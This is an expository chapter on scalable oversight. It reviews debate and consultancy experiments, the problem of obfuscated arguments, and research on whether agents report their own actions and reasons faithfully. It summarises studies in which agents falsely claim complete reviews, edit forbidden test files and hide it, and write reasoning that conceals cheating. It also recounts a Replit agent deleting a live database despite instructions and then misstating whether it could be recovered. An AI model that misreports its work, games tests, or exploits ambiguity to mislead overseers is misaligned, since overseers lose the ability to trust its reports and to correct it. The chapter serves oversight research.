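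Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that when people played the debaters and the judge, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from weak points. They also made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them.

An agent could exploit ambiguity in the same way. Suppose it says report.csv contains "a summary for each supplier". When the overseer worries about disclosing too much, the agent says this means one total per supplier. When the overseer asks whether the auditor will have enough detail, the agent says the summary lists each invoice. Each answer sounds fine on its own, but the two contradict each other.

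Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the experimenters save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since. The opponent can then attack the meaning the copy settles on or, if its answers are inconsistent, show them to the judge. Unlike a witness in court, a software agent is fairly easy to copy. Tools that store the state of a paused run, like the one in OpenAI's documentation, could in principle let an overseer put the same question to several copies that haven't seen one another's answers.

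Copies of an agent can give consistent answers that are still wrong. If the agent made an honest mistake, its copies would all repeat it, and copies following the same planted instruction might all tell the same lie. Cross-examination is better at exposing answers that change with the conversation. In theory, it lets debate settle problems well beyond PSPACE, but that result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

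### Arguments too large to check

Barnes and Christiano found a problem that cross-examination didn't solve, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that both debaters know it contains an error but neither can find it.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false. But saying which one would reveal where a factor lies, and repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost certainly end on a claim that happens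 to be true.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that searching for factors is a poor way to prove a number prime. They were more concerned by their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and found them hard to tell apart from honest ones. A judge who examines a few steps of an obfuscated argument will almost always find them all correct, just as they would be in an honest argument. If one of 500 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find it 2% of the time.

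An honest agent can also produce such an argument. A long justification for changing a database could contain one bad assumption that neither the agent nor a second agent reviewing it can locate. The overseer could ask about any step and still get a sensible answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task from finding the error to estimating probabilities. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims to break down further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. This continues until the claims are simple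 enough for a human to judge.

Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can in effect reject the argument without finding the flaw, by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that they are not all true. The prover gains little by picking any one claim, because that claim is probably true, and the estimator's 90% is then off by only ten percentage points.

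But an estimator can cast doubt on honest arguments in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 5% × ρ chance of being wrong. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, so 5% doubts about the individual studies produce at most a 20% doubt about that claim. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, so 5% doubts about the steps could produce as much as a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

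Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect to come out ahead of any estimator if it knows the answers to all the smaller claims and has a stable argument. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can, on average, hold down a dishonest prover's rewards, even if the argument is unstable. In July 2026 they published a corrected version, after three of them found an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem caused by its definition of stability. The guarantee concerns what debaters learn to do over many debates, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in each one. The number of smaller claims in each round also has to stay small, because the estimator's work grows very quickly with it.

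An overseer could apply the same idea by refusing an action when the agent's case depends on a long chain of steps, even if no single step looks wrong. The agent could then offer evidence that doesn't depend on every step, such as several separate tests of the code it wants to run. This policy would lower the legitimate approval rate, because some harmless actions have only a fragile justification.

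## Do judges who can ask questions reach more accurate verdicts?

The theorems about interactive proofs and debate assume a questioner who carries out every check correctly. Since 2022, researchers have been testing how well ordinary people do. Most set out to test debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers. Many compared it with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can usually ask questions. Consultancy is much closer than debate to an overseer questioning an agent.

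### Hiding the story from the judge

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers usually choose science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experts can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the experts write. One answer is correct, and the other is the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting. The stories are fictional, so general knowledge doesn't help the judge. Experts can quote from the story, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text.

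A genuine quotation can still support a wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives the example of a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character who expects to have "a good-sized community built up". The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made. A judge who verifies the quotations learns that the characters spoke these words, but not whether the words answer the question.

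The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, written by people who knew the text. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about as well without any arguments.

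Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did better than both the assistant alone and people without it. Because the people without the assistant had no help at all, the study doesn't separate the value of asking questions from the value of what the assistant knew.

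### Questioning a skilled liar

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used people as the experts, to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. Twelve of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. In both debates and consultancies, judges could question the experts and decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

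When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time, even though they could ask any question and knew the consultant might well be lying. If accepting a wrong answer is like approving a harmful proposal, this corresponds to an unsafe approval rate of 40%.

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning did bring out the evidence in some other sessions. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did. The judges agreed that consultancies were considerably harder to judge than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or holding something back.

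The judges were also too confident. Each judge gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave an answer 95% would lose 0.07 points if it was right and 4.3 if it was wrong. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored −1, which is better than their average, if they had asked nothing and given both answers 50%.

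When GPT-4 took over as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that this was because GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge who caught it in a lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, had strong evidence that its answer was wrong. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge never found such evidence and might go on doubting it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its performance is a poor guide to how well current agents could lie.

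### More persuasive AI experts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their AI experts more persuasive by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of its argument for each turn and using the one that a model rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 trained human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

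Consultancy therefore helped judges a good deal, even though the consultant was wrong half the time. But it gave them both verified quotations and the chance to ask questions, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 18-point gain. Khan and colleagues ran two versions of each format, which differed in who asked the questions.

| Format | Number of experts | Who questioned them |
|---|---|---|
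| Static debate | Two | Nobody |
| Interactive debate | Two | The human judge |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The human judge |

Khan and colleagues found that judges were as accurate in static debate as in interactive debate, where the judge can ask questions. This surprised them, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever the judge is unsure about. Perhaps the opposing debater had already raised most of what the judge would have asked. An overseer questioning a single agent has no opposing debater to rely on, so the result doesn't show that the overseer's questions would be useless.

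In static consultancy, the judge read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. In interactive consultancy, the judge asked the questions. Comparing the two tests whether it matters who asks the questions, not whether asking questions helps. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. If the same is true of approvals, software could question the agent and give the overseer the transcript, which might save time.

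Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges, which let them try more variations. These judges were less accurate in interactive debates than in static ones, but in consultancy they became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, up to six. Consultants became less persuasive with more rounds, whether they were arguing for the right or the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that a model judge becomes less inclined to agree as it asks more questions. In an approval step, this tendency would lower the approval rates for both legitimate and unsafe actions. The extra rounds also gave consultants more chances to present evidence, so the gain in accuracy may not come from the questions alone.

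Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Khan and colleagues think that the consultants already argued well for right answers, so choosing their most persuasive drafts mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones. Arnesen and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained experts to win instead of choosing among drafts. Training debaters raised a model judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants brought no such improvement, though their judge couldn't ask questions. Developers who trained agents to win approval would put them under the same pressure as these consultants, which is the danger that Mitchell and colleagues described.

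### What the judges failed to find out

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The judges often asked for contrary evidence, but the consultant offered passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have disproved it. In another 14%, the judge sided with the consultant even though it had produced no plausible evidence.

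When a consultant offers no contrary evidence, it may be hiding some or there may be none. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which, and so can't treat silence as bad news the way Milgrom's customer does. An overseer who asks an agent whether it touched any other files, and is told no, has the same problem unless they can check a log.

Much of the judges' accuracy in these experiments came from verified quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested model judges in three versions of the experiment, in which the experts could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both debate and consultancy, these judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judges less accurate because it made it easier for an expert on the wrong side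 to mislead them. Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the input to its automated check for a similar reason.

### Experiments since 2025

Most newer experiments use questions on which people already have opinions instead of hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after a session with either one AI adviser (consultancy) or two (debate), all built on GPT-4o. They could ask questions in both formats. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

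The sessions with a single adviser changed many minds, as the results show when they are divided by whether the adviser was right.

| Single adviser's position | Sessions | Judge agreed beforehand | Judge agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

Agreement rose by about 22 points when the adviser was right and by about 23 when it was wrong. In terms of approvals, these judges became much more willing to say yes but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. The average also combines opposite changes in the two groups, with accuracy falling by about seven points among people with mainstream views and rising by five among sceptics.

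In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the expert. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and the history of supersonic airliners. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and confidence rose from 58 to 68.

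Carro and colleagues had the debate group read debates generated beforehand, while the consultancy group chatted with the model. The groups therefore differed both in whether the expert had an opponent and in whether participants could ask questions. The debate group also started out less accurate, and the nine-point gap between the groups at the end could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that participants became more confident after consultancy. An overseer who feels more confident after questioning an agent shouldn't treat that confidence as evidence that the action is safe.

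### Conversation compared with a bare answer

In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Others couldn't ask anything and saw only a single line giving the supposedly correct answer.

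The last of the five questions was the one each student had been most confident about and had answered correctly. The assistant always recommended the wrong answer to it. Of the students who talked to the assistant, 42% gave up their right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line. But the line included no reasons, so the difference could come from the assistant's arguments, from the exchange of questions and answers, or from both. The experiment therefore doesn't compare questioning with a good written request.

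On the four earlier questions, conversation helped students tell good advice from bad. Jones and colleagues looked at students who had initially disagreed with the assistant and never learned the correct answers. In conversation, the assistant persuaded 81% of them when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the single line, it persuaded 25% and 32%. Conversation therefore increased acceptance of both kinds of advice, but much more for good advice. This is the best evidence in these experiments that talking to one expert can improve judgment, although the analysis was exploratory and the improvement may have come more from the assistant's reasons than from the students' questions.

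The benefit seems to depend on what the person already knows. The students had been very confident about the earlier questions. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had the assistant challenge students on a question they felt unsure about. It persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. So an overseer might catch a false statement about a project they know well but learn little by asking about an unfamiliar command, even though that is when they would most want to ask.

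Students learned to distrust a bad assistant only if they found out the correct answer after each question. With that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21% of them on the last question, and one that had been right four times persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded 48%. Overseers may get little such feedback, because an approved action can do harm that nobody notices for weeks.

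Jones and colleagues also asked students in the experiment with unsure final questions why the assistant had made false statements. The students thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the assistant to argue for wrong answers. Overseers may also find it hard to tell whether an agent has made a mistake or is concealing something, even after talking to it.

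### From choosing an answer to approving an action

An overseer usually faces one agent with one proposal, so consultancy is the better comparison and the higher figures for debate don't apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also treats a person questioning a single model as consultancy. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check misses 20% of false claims when done properly, and an overseer does it wrong 10% of the time. If every check done wrong passes the claim, 28% of false claims get through, and improving the check alone can't bring that below 10%.

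Consultancy may make questioning look worse than it would be with a real agent. Michael and colleagues intended their consultancy as a worst case, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that experimenters can weaken consultancy by making the consultant defend an answer it would not endorse. Open consultancy is fairer because it doesn't force the consultant to argue for a false answer. Most agents propose an action because it seems to be the right next step, and an agent that isn't committed to winning might admit a problem when the overseer asks about it. But consultancy could also make questioning look better than it would be. Judges easily caught GPT-4 when it had to defend wrong answers, and an agent that sincerely believes its own mistake might show no signs that it is wrong.

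The overseer may also be able to see evidence that these experiments hid. Judges saw only the passages an expert chose to quote, about 6% of the story in consultancies in the study by Michael and colleagues. An overseer with an independent record can look up the rest. That would address the most common cause of error in both hidden-story studies, if the record contains the decisive fact and the overseer finds it. The agent's answers could help with the search. For example, if the agent says it built report.csv from the summary sheet, the overseer knows which log entry to check.

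The experiments are designed so that the expert is wrong half the time, but harmful proposals are probably rare in ordinary use. An overseer who knew this would probably approve more proposals than these judges did, both harmful and harmless.

A long run of good proposals may also make the overseer easier to mislead. In the experiment with unsure final questions, Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer each time. An assistant that had been right on all four earlier questions then persuaded 96% of students to accept a false answer, compared with 71% for one that had been right on two. These figures come from only 45 students, but they suggest that a reliable agent's rare mistakes could be the hardest to catch by talking to it.

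Judges in these studies also had more time and fewer distractions. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged about 11 minutes, while volunteers approving actions in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took between 16 and 39 seconds per decision. The judges' only job was to find the right answer, and they had no unfinished work waiting on the verdict. They may therefore have been more accurate than an overseer could be in the middle of a task.

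A judge must choose between two fixed answers, but an overseer can refuse the action, ask the agent to check a file, or request a safer version, such as a file with only the invoice totals. The experiments measured only whether judges picked the correct answer, so they don't show how often questioning would lead to a safer proposal.

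## How far can an agent's answers about its own actions be trusted?

Unlike most of the experts in the consultancy experiments, an ordinary agent has no assigned answer to defend, so the value of questioning it depends on how accurately it describes its own work.

An agent's answer can be wrong for different reasons. Suppose the overseer asks the agent why it copied individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent may have no access to the cause, because the choice came from calculations inside the model that left no record it can read. It may produce a plausible story, such as that auditors usually want line items. Or it may conceal something by giving an answer that contradicts what the model represents as true, perhaps in reasoning the overseer never sees.

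| Problem | Possible answer | A question that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the cause | A guess, or "I'm not sure" | "Would you have copied the rows without the vendor's note?", followed by a test on a copy of the agent that hasn't read the note |
| A plausible story | "Auditors usually want line items" | "Which file or message asked for line items?" |
| Concealment | "The file holds only totals" | "What does row 40 contain?", checked against the file |

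An overseer can check what an agent says it did against files and logs, but answers about its reasons need other tests.

### What the agent says it did

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "unfaithful reporting" for an agent's false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured one common kind in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents built on 12 models to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Software recorded which files' contents had reached the agent. The test was lenient, because it counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

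The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In those 774 runs, they falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and didn't mention the unopened files another 213 times. Models differed in whether they made the false claim or the omission.

| Model | Incomplete reviews (of 100) | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
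| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. An overseer who hears "I checked everything" from such an agent learns little, because a reassuring answer is informative only if the agent gives it less often when there is a problem.

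Smyth and colleagues didn't ask the agents any follow-up questions. Asking "Which files did you not open?" might well have helped with Grok-4.6, which mostly didn't mention the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5's reply is harder to guess, because it had already claimed to have read files it hadn't opened. Both agents had the correct answer in their context, the text they work from, and an overseer could have checked their replies against the log. The rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

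Agents that delegate work to other agents create a further problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review, most became more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model. An agent that has delegated a file may know only what its helper reported, so the overseer should ask which parts the agent checked itself.

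Users also encounter misreporting outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agent failures and found that the agent misrepresented its own actions in 679 of them (10.3%). One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The accounts cover only failures that people chose to write about, so they don't show how often agents misreport in general.

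A model's reasoning sometimes contains information that its report omits. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 short programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, or by writing code to satisfy the contradictory test. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, respectively. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95%, but clearly disclosed it in 27%.

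An overseer could have asked these agents whether any test conflicted with the specification, since they had at least noticed the conflict. Asking about their principles would have been much less useful. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut when Ozer and Nti presented it with dilemmas about work. Clearer instructions were more effective than either question could have been. In a later experiment with all five models and two others, adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes.

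An overseer who reads only the record can also mistake an honest agent for a liar. *Truthgate* (2026) describes 36 runs in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on similar impossible tasks. In one version of the test, nine runs looked like false claims of success from the record alone. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and mentioned the edit in its report, for example as fixing a typo. The researchers counted this as disclosure, but an overseer would still have needed to ask what the typo was. The agent hid no failures in the 36 runs, which is compatible with a true concealment rate of up to about 8%.

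### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted deleting the data without permission and said it had panicked. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database. Lemkin reported on X that he tried the rollback anyway and that it worked.

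Lemkin could easily confirm the agent's admission that it had deleted the records, because they were gone. Its remark about panic was plausible in human terms, but nothing he could inspect would have confirmed it. Its statement about recovery was false but not necessarily a lie, since the agent may not have known what Replit's rollback could do. The agent's frankness about the deletion made the rest of its account sound more reliable than it was.

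Lemkin asked about recovery after the damage was done, but "Can we undo this?" is also a natural question to ask before approving an action, and an agent can be as wrong then as Replit's was. The overseer may needlessly refuse an action if the agent wrongly says recovery is impossible, or approve a destructive one if it wrongly says recovery is possible. The overseer should rely on a tested backup or the platform's documentation, and can reasonably ask the agent to find either one.

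### Why the agent says it did it

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. To test this, researchers need to know the true cause, so they often plant it themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, the hint had presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

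Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates varied more with model family and training method than with size. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the measurements are somewhat uncertain.

These rates describe the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which an overseer may never see. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but some may just have left it out, since answers are usually shorter than reasoning and nobody had asked whether a hint played a part. An overseer could ask directly, "Did the vendor's note affect what you put in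 the file?" These experiments don't show how truthfully a model would reply.

A model that isn't hiding anything may still be unable to identify the cause of its action. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can observe their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity for ordinary text. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right place and strength. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up the other details they gave about what the thought was like.

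Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results demonstrate introspection. In Lindsey's test, a model could answer correctly by noticing that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had altered its internal activity. They therefore added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the prompt's influence. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models because only Anthropic can alter those models' internal activity.

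Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models were no better at this than at judging the temperature of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence overall that models have special access to their own states.

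An agent that explains why it copied the invoice rows may be rereading the conversation and inferring a likely reason, much as an outsider would. That can save the overseer time, because the agent can search a long log quickly. But the explanation is then a hypothesis about the cause, and the overseer should ask for the log entries that support it.

### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for explanations. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

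Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 81% with it, the explanation has added 6 of a possible 25 percentage points, for a score of 24%. A score of zero would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative score would mean it made predictions worse.

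Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but such knowledge doesn't require a model to observe its own calculations. A model has the same tendencies when it explains an answer as when it gives one, so it may be able to describe those tendencies well.

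Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although an overseer who had read the explanation would have expected it to continue straight.

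Overseers could put an agent's explanation to the same kind of test. If the agent says the vendor's note had nothing to do with the copied rows, software could restore the run to the point before the agent read the note, remove the note and let a copy of the agent continue. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can respond differently to identical input, so a single rerun proves little. If the agent copied the rows in nine of ten runs with the note and one of ten without it, the overseer would have good evidence that the note was the cause, despite the agent's denial. Such reruns would need a safe copy of the files and tools, and would be worth the trouble only for important actions.

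### Training a model to confess

Developers can train a model to give better answers about its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only on how honest and complete it is. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting to a broken instruction doesn't reduce that reward.

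In one example, OpenAI asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making them the right length, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems better suited to revealing what an agent would otherwise conceal than to revealing errors it doesn't know about.

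An approval step would make it harder to keep the confession separate from the main reward. An overseer who reads a confession may refuse the action, and often should. If developers then trained the agent to complete more tasks or win more approvals, confessing honestly would reduce its reward. To avoid this, developers would have to exclude refusals that followed a confession from that training, or reward the confession enough to offset the loss.

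OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) studies how well a second model can detect an agent's misbehaviour. Detection improved when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the second model the reasoning the agent wrote while answering. An overseer who sees only the answers may not get the same benefit. An earlier paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that reading an agent's reasoning can reveal cheating far better than watching only its actions and outputs. It also found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one this way.

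### When training discourages disclosure

Reasoning is useful for oversight only if training hasn't made it less candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published when Google released the model in October 2026, describes a small training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

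*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total amount of cheating also grew by 26%, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

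Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. Google cites the run to explain why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. The result concerns reasoning, but training agents on overseers' approvals could make their answers misleading in the same way, much as Mitchell and colleagues warned.

Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a common training technique that penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly.

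### Honesty prompts and lie detectors

The way someone asks a question can matter a great deal when a model is withholding a fact. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that deny or leave out facts on censored topics. Adding several examples of other questions with answers to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15.3 to 76.9 and reduced the share of its responses that contained lies from 37.6% to 13.1%. GPT-4.1 Mini, the reference model, scored 94.0 for honesty. The method was less effective with Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty score rose from 27.1 to 50.5.

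The models therefore already contained the facts, but ordinary questions had failed to bring most of them out. Developers could build such examples into the software that relays an overseer's questions, so that overseers wouldn't have to write the examples themselves. But a model learns facts about censored topics in training, whereas an overseer wants to know about an action the agent has just proposed, and the method might work differently for that kind of question.

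Because people are poor at recognising lies from the words alone, researchers have also tried to detect them from a model's internal activity. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a detector that asks a model whether it lied in its last message, then examines the model's activity as it answers yes or no instead of relying on the answer. The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that caught 65% of lies and cleared 99% of honest answers would score 0.82.

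Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79, so the wording made little difference. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a different detector, used with and without a scripted exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. Overall, the detector worked about as well with or without the exchange, which helped on some tests with Llama models but made detection worse with Qwen models.

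*Liars' Bench* (2025) tested three detection techniques on 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. The techniques systematically missed certain kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone wasn't enough to show that the model had lied. Overseers who have no independent record of the agent's actions face the same problem. Detectors that read a model's internal activity also need access to the model itself, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers.

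An agent could sincerely but wrongly believe that report.csv held only totals, and even a perfect lie detector would not catch the mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes an honest answer, which gives the agent's best guess, from a true one. Developers can reward true answers only to questions about things they can observe. Similarly, an overseer has to open the file to find out whether an honest answer is correct.

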